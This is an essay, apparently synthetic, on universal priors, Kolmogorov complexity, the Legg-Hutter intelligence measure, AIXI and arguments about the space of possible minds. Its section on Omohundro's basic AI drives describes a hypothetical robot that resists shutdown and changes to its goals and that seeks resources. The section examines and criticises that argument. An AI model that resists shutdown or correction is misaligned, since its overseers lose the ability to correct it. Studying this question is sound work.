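# Universal priors over agents, and what they show about which intelligent agents can exist

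## Agents, programs and the universal prior

A universal prior weights every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as part of a theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence without knowing what sort of process produces it. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it from predictors to agents, which act on their surroundings as well as observe them, and he and Shane Legg later based a general measure of intelligence on it. The same kind of weighting can apply to agents themselves, or to the goals they pursue.

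The approach bears on what people can say about intelligent agents in general. There is little direct evidence on this question because every mind that people have studied closely comes from one planet. Humans and other animals share an ancestry, and humans built the machines. Legg and Hutter (2007) faced this difficulty in *Universal Intelligence* when they looked for a definition of intelligence that would fit flies and robots as well as people. Tests that humans devise tend to favour human senses and motives, whereas rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell. Biological success is no better a measure, since bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth by number of offspring.

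The general question contains four narrower ones: whether a particular agent can exist, how capable it is, what it aims at, and how common agents like it are. An answer to one seldom settles another. Imagine a machine that plans better than any human being and uses the ability only to stack bricks. A proof that it can exist doesn't establish how common such machines would be, and a high score for planning doesn't establish what it aims at. An agent can also exist in different senses. Its rule for choosing actions may be a mathematical function that no computer can run, or one that a computer could run in principle although nobody could build one fast enough. To say how common a kind of agent is, someone must first choose what to count and how much weight to give each case. A prior supplies these weights, and the results depend on whether it is defined over environments, agents' rules of action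 or goals.

### The interaction loop

The formal work starts from a deliberately simple model of an agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that exchange symbols in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that signals how good the agent's current situation is. The growing record of actions, observations and rewards is called the history.

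A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment is the matching rule on the other side, which gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history. In symbols, with *o*, *r* and *a* for observation, reward and action:

policy: π(aₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … oₖrₖ)

environment: μ(oₖrₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … oₖ₋₁rₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁)

Neither definition restricts what happens inside an agent. Legg and Hutter count both an algorithm that outputs the digits of √e and a human pushing buttons as policies.

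For example, a thermostat might have three possible perceptions, which Legg and Hutter use as an illustration: cold with reward 0, warm with reward 1 and hot with reward 0.3. Its actions might be "heat on", which moves the room one step up this scale, and "heat off", which moves it one step down, stopping at the ends. An ordinary thermostat turns the heat on when the room is cold and off otherwise. Starting from cold, it alternates between cold and warm, for an average reward of 0.5. A policy that turns the heat off only when the room is hot soon alternates between warm and hot, and averages 0.65. Always leaving the heat on averages 0.3 in the long run.

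A reward is a signal from the environment, while a utility function is a rule that scores whole histories or outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. Hutter defines utility as the sum of future rewards, so in his model rewards determine utility. But someone who keeps chocolate in the room could use a utility function that ignores the rewards and subtracts a point for every hot reading. By that measure, the ordinary thermostat beats the policy that earned 0.65. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies agents with goals other than the sum of rewards.

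When the policy and environment are both computable, Hutter models each as a program. The two are symmetrical until reward is introduced, so a method for weighting programs can weight either one. Each program has private memory that the other cannot access. This is an idealisation, because any real agent is an embedded agent, which runs on part of the world it acts in.

### Why equal weights fail

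Measuring how well a policy does in general requires a weighted average over environments. With infinitely many programs, equal weights would all have to be zero. When the number of cases is finite, equal weights are possible, but they make learning impossible.

The no-free-lunch theorems prove the second point. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a version for classification in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. A problem here is any assignment of labels to items, where the sets of labels and items are both finite. A learning algorithm sees the correct labels for some items and guesses the others, and its loss is the share of guesses that are wrong. When all possible problems are weighted equally, every algorithm has an expected loss of exactly (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels, the expected loss is one half, the same as for random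 guessing.

Suppose the items are four days and the labels are the sky's possible colours, blue and green. There are sixteen problems, one for each way of labelling the days. If the sky was blue on the first three days, two problems still fit, one in which it is blue on the fourth day and one in which it is green. If every problem has equal weight, the two colours are then equally likely. A longer record doesn't help. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, even after a thousand years of blue skies, green is as likely as blue tomorrow.

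Weighting all problems equally assumes that the past carries no information about the future, which is a strong assumption and not a neutral starting point. Nearly all the problems in the average have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) recounts other theorems showing that optimisers and search algorithms also perform equally on average if they satisfy certain conditions. Lattimore and Hutter add that optimisation is more complex, because the actions affect what one observes next. An agent's actions also affect what it observes next.

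### Building the prior

The construction begins with a Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any other Turing machine can run, provided it first receives a description of that machine. Choose one universal machine, *U*, as the reference machine, and write its programs in binary. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* is then the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

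K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The programs have to be prefix-free, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. The machine can then recognise where a program ends without a special end marker. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. If each string of length *n* receives a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, these four receive 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one. By Kraft's inequality, the total for a prefix-free set never exceeds one. If every string were allowed, the sum would diverge, because the 2ⁿ strings of each length *n* would together add one to it.

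If the machine reads random bits, each set by a coin toss, the chance that they spell out a particular program of length *n* is 2⁻ⁿ. The chance *m(x)* that the machine outputs *x* and halts is therefore the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs *p* that output *x*. The shortest of these programs contributes 2^(−K(x)). *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) cites a theorem, proved by Leonid Levin in 1974, that the sum is at most a constant times this term. Random programs therefore give simple outputs high probability.

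*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as a justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. It gives equal weight to all programs of some great length, then counts the ways a shorter core program can be padded to that length. If the length is 100 bits, a core program of 10 bits can be padded with arbitrary digits in 2⁹⁰ ways and one of 20 bits in only 2⁸⁰, about a thousand times fewer. The preference for short programs therefore comes from indifference over programs. Indifference over outputs would lead back to the no-free-lunch theorem, and the padding argument does not by itself show why one should be indifferent over programs instead.

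The universal prior applies the same weights to hypotheses. If *ν* is a hypothesis, such as an environment, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, its weight is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Each extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's weight, but every computable hypothesis has a positive weight. A mixture averages all the hypotheses using these weights, and one can use it as a single predictor or environment.

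Some decline in weight is unavoidable. The weights can sum to at most one, so at most a thousand programs can each have a weight of one thousandth or more, and in any infinite list the very long programs must have very little. But this argument does not require the weights to be 2^(−K). A consistent prior could favour programs of a billion bits over shorter ones and decline only beyond that length.

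The weights fall steeply as the shortest program gets longer. For example, a short program with a loop and a counter can print "01" a million times, which makes two million digits. The number one million takes 20 bits, and if the rest of the program takes 180 bits on the reference machine (a figure for illustration only), then K is at most 200 and the weight is at least 2⁻²⁰⁰, about one in 10⁶⁰. A record of a million coin tosses is half as long but usually has a far smaller weight. There are fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, against 2^1,000,000 possible results, so fewer than one result in a million has a program even 21 bits shorter than itself. For a typical result, the shortest program is in effect a copy of the digits, and the weight is close to 2^(−1,000,000), or one in 10^301,030.

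Describing a fair coin takes much less information than listing the results of its flips. The phrase "a million random digits" is short, but it does not identify the digits. The hypothesis that each digit is 0 or 1 with probability one half needs only a short program, say 100 bits, so a noisy environment can have high weight. Suppose the digits 0101… begin to arrive, and compare the coin hypothesis with a 180-bit program that prints "01" endlessly. The coin hypothesis starts with 2⁸⁰ times the weight of the loop, but this ratio halves with every digit, because the loop predicts each digit with certainty and the coin hypothesis gives it probability one half. The two have equal weight after 80 digits, and after 90 the loop has about a thousand times more.

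### Changing the reference machine

All these lengths depend on the choice of *U*. The invariance theorem limits how much. Take two universal machines, *U* and *V*, and an interpreter, a program that makes *U* behave like *V*. Any program for *V* becomes a program for *U* when the interpreter goes in front of it, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where *c* is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on *x*. The same argument in the other direction gives another constant, and with *c* as the larger of the two the complexities never differ by more than *c*.

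The choice of machine matters less when the complexities being compared differ by much more than the length of the interpreter. With an interpreter of 1,000 bits, a change of machine cannot reverse the order of two objects with complexities of 200 bits and a million bits. It can easily reverse the order of two hypotheses of 300 and 400 bits, and it can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly 10³⁰¹. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concedes that for any string, however complex, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. It argues that such a machine would be unnatural. A natural machine would be one with a short interpreter on some machine that everyone accepts, but nobody has agreed on that reference machine, and the treatise admits that choosing the "most natural" one would be circular.

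One can choose a universal machine that predicts any continuation one likes after a short string, but the predictions from different machines converge as the string grows. For agents that act, however, the choice can have a lasting effect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that a badly chosen universal prior can prevent AIXI, Hutter's agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that prior, from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

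### How well it predicts, and why no computer can run it

The strongest result in favour of the universal prior is a bound on its prediction errors, which Solomonoff proved in 1978. Let M(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with the string *x* when its input is random bits. The predicted probability that a given digit follows *x* is the probability of *x* followed by that digit, divided by M(x). If some computable probability distribution *μ* generates the sequence, then the expected squared differences between these predictions and the true probabilities, summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most K(μ)(ln 2)/2, in the form Hutter and colleagues give. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, and the bound is smaller when *μ* is simpler.

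Suppose a sequence is deterministic and its shortest program has K bits.

1. That program alone guarantees that M gives every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K).
2. The probability of a beginning is the product of the probabilities that M gave to each correct digit in turn. Taking logarithms, the sum of −ln(probability of the correct digit) is at most K ln 2.
3. For any probability *q*, the shortfall 1 − q is no larger than −ln q. So the probabilities that M ever puts on wrong digits add up to at most K ln 2.

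For the endless "01" loop of 180 bits, the limit is about 125 over an infinite run.

The bound limits the total error but not how late errors can occur, which matters in practice. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a second bound, on future errors, that depends on the complexity of the process given the data so far. If the data consist of one million-bit image repeated over and over, the first bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors. After the image has appeared once, the second bound allows only a small constant number more, because the rest of the data just repeats it. M also behaves oddly in some cases. After *n* ones in a row, the probability it gives to a zero coming next is roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is slightly higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093 because a round number takes fewer bits to describe.

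Under the universal prior, algorithms also no longer all perform equally well, as they do in the no-free-lunch theorem, though the proven difference is only barely enough to separate them. Lattimore and Hutter show that when problems come from Solomonoff's prior and the learner sees all but a fixed number of the labels, some algorithm has an expected loss below one half once the problem is large enough. Their proof relies on a single very simple problem, in which every label is 1. This problem's weight stays above a fixed positive amount however large the set of items grows, so guessing 1 when all the labels so far have been 1 reduces the expected loss. Lattimore and Hutter call the proposition "extremely weak" and note that under some non-uniform priors, every algorithm still has the same expected loss.

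None of this explains why the world should be simple. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* claims that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning if the data is simple. Solomonoff's bound also has conditions, though weaker ones. The process generating the data must be computable, and the bound is useful only if the process's complexity is small compared with the amount of data.

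The drawback of this generality is that no program can compute K or M. Finding the shortest program for *x* would require running all the shorter candidates. Some of them run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones (the halting problem). The result for K can also be proved by contradiction. Suppose some program could compute K for every string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and stop. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print.

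K(*x*) can be approximated only from above. Any program found for *x* gives an upper limit on K(*x*), but there is in general no way to confirm that no shorter program exists. Levin proposed a computable substitute that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, and file compressors give rough upper limits for many practical purposes. Solomonoff's ideal predictor and AIXI are mathematical functions that no program can compute, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes even the algorithms that approximate AIXI as impractical.

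### Environments, policies or goals

The recipe works for anything a program can express. AIXI, as *From AGI to ASI* describes it, weights each computable environment together with its reward function. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) keeps the rest of the method but puts the prior over rules that predict an agent's future rewards directly from its history and next action, without modelling the environment. One could also weight policies or utility functions by the length of their programs.

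These choices can give very different results, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* shows with the example of drawing a ball from an urn 1,000 times and putting it back each time. Equal weights on the possible counts of black balls make 500 black balls as likely as none. Equal weights on the possible sequences of draws make 500 black balls about 10³⁰⁰ times as likely as none, because about that many sequences contain 500 black balls and only one contains none.

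Similarly, many goals can share the same best policy. In the thermostat's room, leaving the heat on forever is the best policy for getting as many hot readings as possible, for burning as much fuel as possible, and for a great many other goals. If each agent follows the best policy for its goal, a prior on goals adds together the weights of all the goals that lead to this behaviour, while a prior on policies counts the behaviour once, weighted by its own shortest program. Estimates of how common such agents are can therefore differ considerably between the two priors. A prior on environments can be used to calculate how much reward the policy collects on average, but not how common such agents are, because it assigns no weight to agents.

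## Reasoning about possible minds from intuition

People usually predict what an unfamiliar mind will do by imagining themselves in its place. To guess how a colleague will react to a cancelled flight, for example, they imagine standing at the airport desk, notice an urge to argue or look for a train, and adjust for what they know about the colleague. The method needs no theory of how brains work, because the predictor's own brain serves as a model of the other one.

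It works only if the two brains turn similar situations into similar decisions. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) defines mutual understanding between two minds as producing similar outputs from the same inputs. Humans come fairly close to this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, points out in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* that all humans share one brain architecture and that members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. Evolution also tends to preserve a gene that many other genes rely on, because most changes to it break something. This is why ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Two AI designs need not share any such inheritance, and Yudkowsky suggests that they could be less alike than a person and a petunia.

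Resemblance matters less when the predictor knows how the other system works. Anyone can predict a thermostat from its rule, although it has nothing in common with a brain. Problems arise when people know little about a system and use themselves as the model. Yudkowsky describes two resulting mistakes. People may assume that the other mind would do what they would do, or they may think of reasons against an action and conclude that no mind could take it. Human brains produce boredom, but a planning program has it only if something in the program produces it. A reader could easily make the second mistake by feeling that anything as clever as the brick-stacking machine would get bored with bricks. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* compares using oneself as the model to asking about the customs of a strange tribe across the river, whose members are still human.

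### Sloman's space of possible minds

The computer scientist Aaron Sloman posed the wider question in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted to include what researchers had learned from animals and computers. He expected many divisions in the space of possible minds and rejected the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without: "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". Thermostats and engine speed controllers would lie at one of its many extremes.

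Sloman proposed that researchers survey what different minds can do, including internal activities such as recognising a face, and study which mechanisms produce those abilities. For the second task, he thought of minds as virtual machines, which software creates on top of hardware. In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he added the niches that minds occupy, meaning the sets of requirements that each sort of mind has to meet. *The Foundations of Psychology* sets out a similar study of all possible organisations for minds, not only those that psychologists find in people.

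Sloman proposed a research programme, but he proved no theorem about what the space contains and assigned no weights to its regions. With his proposal, one can say that two systems differ in a certain ability, but not that one sort of mind is more common than another. Ball thinks the mapping of this space has barely begun. In a later talk, *The Space of Possible Minds* (2026), he argues that people still need to stop using the human mind as the standard for all others.

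### The argument from the number of minds

Yudkowsky's essay argues from the number of possible minds. It considers all minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 strings of a trillion bits, a number with about 301 billion digits. A claim that all these minds do something therefore has 2^trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that one should resist saying that all minds do something or that none do.

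The number is too high as a count of minds, because most strings of bits are not programs for anything resembling a mind. But it is fairly easy to get back to a huge number. Suppose, for illustration, some mind needs a program of a billion bits. The other 999 billion bits can then hold the contents of its memory, which gives 2^999,000,000,000 versions of it.

These versions also show why it is misleading to count each mind as a separate "chance" of an exception. If each mind had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being an exception to some rule, 2⁴⁰ minds (about 1.1 trillion) would contain around 1,100 exceptions on average, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 10^477. But if the shared billion bits determine whether the rule holds, either all the versions obey it or none do. The chance of finding no exception is then 999,999,999 in a billion, the same for any number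 of versions as for a single mind. The number of minds matters only to the extent that they differ in ways that affect whether the rule holds.

Some claims about all minds in the set are also provable. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so none of these minds can do so by following its program. Together, all programs of a trillion bits or fewer can print only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of two trillion binary digits, so no mind in the set could recite any of the other sequences unaided. Yudkowsky allows for cases like the first, since he says only that some mind has "almost any" logically consistent property.

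Arbital's version of the argument counts 2^1,000,000,000 distinct minds from a billion yes-or-no design choices. This avoids counting strings that are not minds, but it assumes that the choices can be combined in any way. In a real design, many combinations might not work.

Neither number shows how common any kind of mind is. If only one mind in 2^trillion has a property, the claim "some mind has it" is still true, although nobody may ever build that mind. Arbital accepts that one can ask what most designs would be like, and adds that if most have an unwelcome property, somebody may be able to find one that lacks it. Weighting all trillion-bit strings equally would give an estimate of how common a property is, but by the padding argument for the universal prior, this weighting would favour minds with short programs.

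The argument does succeed against people who infer what all minds must do from what they can imagine. They need to identify something that all minds share and show how it produces the behaviour. They could also make the claim true by refusing to call anything else a mind, as Yudkowsky reports people have tried, but it would then predict nothing about the machines that the definition excludes.

### Minds as software

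Yampolskiy states the assumption behind such counts. He argues that if materialism is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible, and all minds can be treated as programs that show intelligence when run in a suitable body or virtual world.

A few results follow from this assumption alone. Every program is a finite string of bits, so every mind corresponds to a whole number, and the set of minds is at most countably infinite. If there are any minds, one of them has the smallest number. A simple procedure can generate every mind by going through the numbers in order, but it cannot in general identify which numbers are minds. This is because, by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether a program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The assumption also excludes AIXI, which no program can compute.

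To show that there are infinitely many minds, Yampolskiy needs a rule for when two minds are different. He supposes that knowing one extra fact is enough, so a mind whose favourite number is N differs from a copy whose favourite number is N + 1, and so on. In another of his series, one copy pauses for one nanosecond after every step of its computation, the next pauses for two, and so on. He also suggests getting around Rice's theorem by putting a time limit on the test for being a mind, but the series with delays makes this difficult. If the test consists of running the program and watching it, then for any limit, infinitely many minds in that series would be too slow to show any intelligence within it.

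Yampolskiy also says that the differences between humans are trivial compared with the full range of minds, and that humanity is a small subset of that range. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and any finite number is a negligible fraction of an infinite set. But this would also be true if all the other minds were copies of one person with different favourite numbers, so infinite size alone is no evidence that other minds are strange.

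He further argues that because a human mind has finitely many states, it can never fully understand minds with many more. This also assumes that understanding a system takes a separate state of mind for each state of the system. A person can understand an odometer with any number of digits, even if it has more possible readings than a brain has states, because one short rule describes every reading. Some large minds may have no such short description, but size alone does not prove that a mind lacks one.

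### Omohundro's argument about goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, among other things. This claim doesn't depend on imagining oneself in a machine's place. He calls these tendencies drives and says they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Later writers call the aims involved convergent instrumental goals, meaning things that are useful for most final goals.

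In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so preventing this has high expected utility. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and lessons. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro compares the result to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess. The reasoning requires only a goal, a way to predict the effects of actions, and a rule that picks the action with the best expected result, so it does not depend on human psychology.

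The step about resources has a simple mathematical core. Let *A* be the set of plans open to an agent and *B* a larger set that contains all of *A*. Then

max over A of expected utility ≤ max over B of expected utility

An agent with extra money can leave it unspent, so the money can't make its best plan worse. But the money may not make that plan better either, and the agent has to give something up to get it. An agent whose only goal is to finish one game gains nothing from money once the game is over. An agent also has a reason to avoid being switched off only if it expects to gain more by continuing than it loses by avoiding shutdown. For example, a robot scored on how few games it wins would lose nothing by being unplugged.

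LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two other exceptions, the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent as possible. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro lists three exceptions to the rule that systems preserve their utility functions. The first is a system whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function is zero. The second saves space by deleting parts of a bulky utility function that it expects never to use. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, adds a taste for retaliation and reveals it so that others believe its threats. He regards the first as obscure and the second as unlikely, which may be right, but his "almost all" is a claim about how common goals are, and he gives no weighting of goals to support it. Later writers have tried to supply a weighting with counting arguments.

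Omohundro also has to explain why machines would maximise a utility function. He appeals to the expected utility theorem from economics, according to which an agent is open to exploitation if it does not act as if it maximised expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles without ever being better off. He expects competitors to exploit such flaws when they find them, and expects self-improving machines to look for flaws in themselves and remove them if this doesn't take too many resources. Maximisation is therefore a prediction about self-improving machines, not about every possible mind. Yampolskiy notes that one could build a system with no final goals at all.

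*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by the research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. Unplugging is not a chess move, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to plan against it. This is correct for a program that searches only over board positions. Omohundro, however, assumes that his robot can represent its own plug and the person reaching for it. The robot must therefore be an embedded agent whose world model includes itself, whereas in Hutter's interaction loop nothing in the environment can reach the agent's program. Omohundro's argument applies only to embedded agents with such a model, and playing chess well is no evidence that a system is one.

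Even for agents that plan, informal reasoning has produced different lists of drives. Yampolskiy reports that Mark Waser proposed adding cooperation, arguing that being social is a very effective way to accomplish goals, and that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman reached contrary conclusions. Whether cooperation helps an agent depends on how powerful the other agents are and what they can offer, and none of these arguments specifies a probability distribution over these circumstances.

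### Agents that selection and physics produce

Studying how agents arise may be a better way to predict which ones actually will than cataloguing possible minds. Suppose biologists found animals on another planet. A catalogue of possible minds would hardly help them predict what the animals do, because for almost any behaviour they could name, some possible program produces it. But if the animals evolved, the biologists could expect most of them to avoid being eaten, because lineages that didn't would have left few descendants. This would be true even if the animals couldn't plan, so self-protection in animals is weak evidence for Omohundro's argument, which derives self-protection from planning.

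*Three types of constraints in the space of agents*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, develops this approach. It points out that the processes which create agents do not pick them at random from all the possibilities, and it sorts what limits them into three tentative categories:

- **Thinghood.** An agent has to persist as something distinct from its surroundings. It needs enough isolation to stay intact but enough contact to take in food and information.
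- **Natural selection.** When individuals vary, pass on their traits and survive or reproduce at different rates because of them, the population changes. Each step starts from what earlier steps left, so history limits which designs selection can reach.
- **Reason.** An agent that compares possible actions by their consequences is subject to standards of correct inference and choice, such as the laws of probability, which do not depend on its ancestry.

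In agents that arise from lifeless matter, the constraints take effect in this order, because selection needs stable things to select from and reasoning has to evolve. A designer who builds an agent from scratch doesn't have to follow this order.

The essay's best example of a successful constraint concerns the size of bacteria. Researchers measured how much of a bacterium's volume each component takes up as the cell gets larger. Extrapolating these trends implies that a cell of about 10⁻²¹ cubic metres would be all DNA and one of about 10⁻¹⁵ would be all ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. Most real bacteria fall between these limits, and the exceptions have unusual designs. In the giant *Thiomargarita*, for example, storage compartments fill about 98% of the cell. A biologist could not have derived these limits from a list of every conceivable bacterium. The essay offers no comparable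 law for minds, and it grants that its whole approach may be misguided.

One commenter on the essay goes further, arguing that every agent either evolved or was created by another agent, and that any chain of creators leads back to one that evolved. In the commenter's view, no sane agent would intentionally create something with different goals and the power to enforce them, so created agents should serve the interests of the evolved agents at the start of the chain unless someone made a mistake. The commenter accepts the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, but considers it not very useful and recommends evolutionary psychology and a theory of the mistakes creators tend to make as better guides.

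This is a reasonable claim about which agents are common, and it doesn't conflict with the claim that others are possible. Its weak point is the exception for mistakes. Evolutionary psychology may explain what the creators wanted, but a machine that goes wrong does so because of how it was built, and the commenter concedes that there was no evidence yet about which mistakes a culture would make with its first superintelligence. A machine that serves human interests also doesn't have to think like a human. People designed thermostats to keep themselves comfortable, but nobody can predict what a thermostat will do by imagining how it feels to be cold.

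*Selection Theorems*, a research proposal on the same site, proposes a more mathematical way to reason from selection, by proving what kinds of agents it will favour. Many existing results show only that any strategy without a certain form does worse than some other strategy. To conclude that selection will remove the worse strategy, one must also assume that the better one is available to be selected and that other things are equal. According to the proposal, most such theorems will probably each cover one narrow aspect of agents, but many of them together may narrow down which types can arise.

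## Measuring intelligence across all computable environments

Selection favours agents that do well in their own environments. To compare agents from very different environments, Legg and Hutter based a measure of intelligence on existing definitions of human intelligence.

### From definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed good sense and adapting to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn described intelligence as the capacity to learn from experience, and Robert Sternberg described it as skill in getting what one wants out of life. Legg and Hutter found three ideas recurring in the definitions: an intelligent individual interacts with something outside itself, has a goal at which it can succeed or fail, and has to learn because it doesn't fully know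 its surroundings in advance. They condensed these ideas into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Each part of the sentence then becomes a mathematical term. The agent is a policy, π. Its goal is to collect reward, since rewards can guide dogs and programs that wouldn't understand an explanation of what to do. The range of environments includes every environment μ whose probabilities a program can compute. Legg and Hutter consider this wide enough for practical purposes because no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense. The ability to achieve goals becomes V(π, μ), the policy's expected total reward in the environment.

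Adding up rewards requires deciding how much early ones should count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 every time. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second is ahead by 936 to about 900. Researchers often deal with this by multiplying rewards by a fixed factor below 1 for each cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, however, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever the factor, some tasks require planning further ahead than it encourages.

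Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the timing of rewards can vary between environments. One might give 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on, so that slow learners miss most of the reward. Another might give a thousandth in each of a thousand cycles.

The Legg-Hutter measure adds up the expected rewards, using the universal prior for the weights:

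Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The weights sum to at most 1 and V lies between 0 and 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long can contribute at most 2^(−K) to a score.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard the use of Occam's razor as part of intelligence. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average if simple environments count for more. The weight depends on how complex the environment is, which may differ from how hard it is to do well there. For example, a complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

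### A worked example

Suppose two agents, A and B, each face two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits.

| Environment | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| K = 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116, and B's is 0.5/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.091. If both environments had equal weight, B would score higher, with an average of 0.7 against A's 0.5. A leads by 0.4 in the simpler environment and B leads by 0.8 in the other, so B wins only if the second environment has more than half the weight of the first. Here it has a quarter, because the environments differ in complexity by two bits. A difference of one bit would produce a tie.

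These are only the first two terms of an infinite sum. The two environments together have a weight of 5/32, and all the others could have a combined weight of up to 27/32. A's lead of 0.025 could easily disappear once we include the other environments.

Nobody can compute the sum, because K is uncomputable, but Legg and Hutter argue that it would rank some simple agents sensibly. They put an agent that acts at random near the bottom. An agent ranks higher if it records the average reward that followed each action after each observation, and usually takes the action with the highest average. A third agent, which also takes the previous step into account, ranks above that one, and a fourth, which plans two rewards ahead, ranks higher still.

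The last of these improvements matters in an environment based on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a little and climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle earns more than five times as much as resting for both cycles. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below even the simplest table-keeping agent, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight.

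The ranking is plausible, but Legg and Hutter do not prove it in full. A table that includes more history takes longer to fill, so the third agent could do worse than the second in environments where most of the reward comes early. They are also unsure how humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might do better.

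### Judgements behind the measure

Legg and Hutter describe the measure as "in no way anthropocentric". None of the symbols in the formula refers to humans, but their argument that the formula describes intelligence relies on definitions of human intelligence. They grouped the first ten definitions together because these took a similar view, and they treated some others as less useful. For example, they objected that Lewis Terman's definition, the ability to carry on abstract thinking, only replaces one undefined term with another. The ten therefore agree partly because of how Legg and Hutter chose them.

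Some psychologists consider a young child highly intelligent because it learns quickly, while others emphasise what it cannot yet do. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the answer depends on how soon each environment gives its rewards. They ignore how an agent works inside, so an impossibly large table of stored replies would score as well as a mind that reasons its way to the same actions. They also ignore efficiency, arguing that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

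The AI researcher Pei Wang makes the opposite choice and defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under his definition, an agent with unlimited computing power would not be intelligent at all, let alone the most intelligent. The measure also depends on the choice of reference machine, which can change the ranking of agents, and on the use of reward as the goal. A machine that plans brilliantly to stack bricks would score low if it ignored reward.

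### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI is the policy that maximises the Legg-Hutter measure. At each step it considers every computable environment that could have produced its history and weights each one by simplicity and by how well it predicted that history. It then takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all these environments. In symbols, after a history *h*, it chooses

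aₖ = arg max_a max_π Σ_μ w(μ | h) V(π, μ | h, a)

Here w(μ | h) is the updated weight of environment μ. It equals 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ assigns to the observations and rewards so far, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. V(π, μ | h, a) is the expected future reward in μ if the agent takes action *a* now and follows policy π afterwards.

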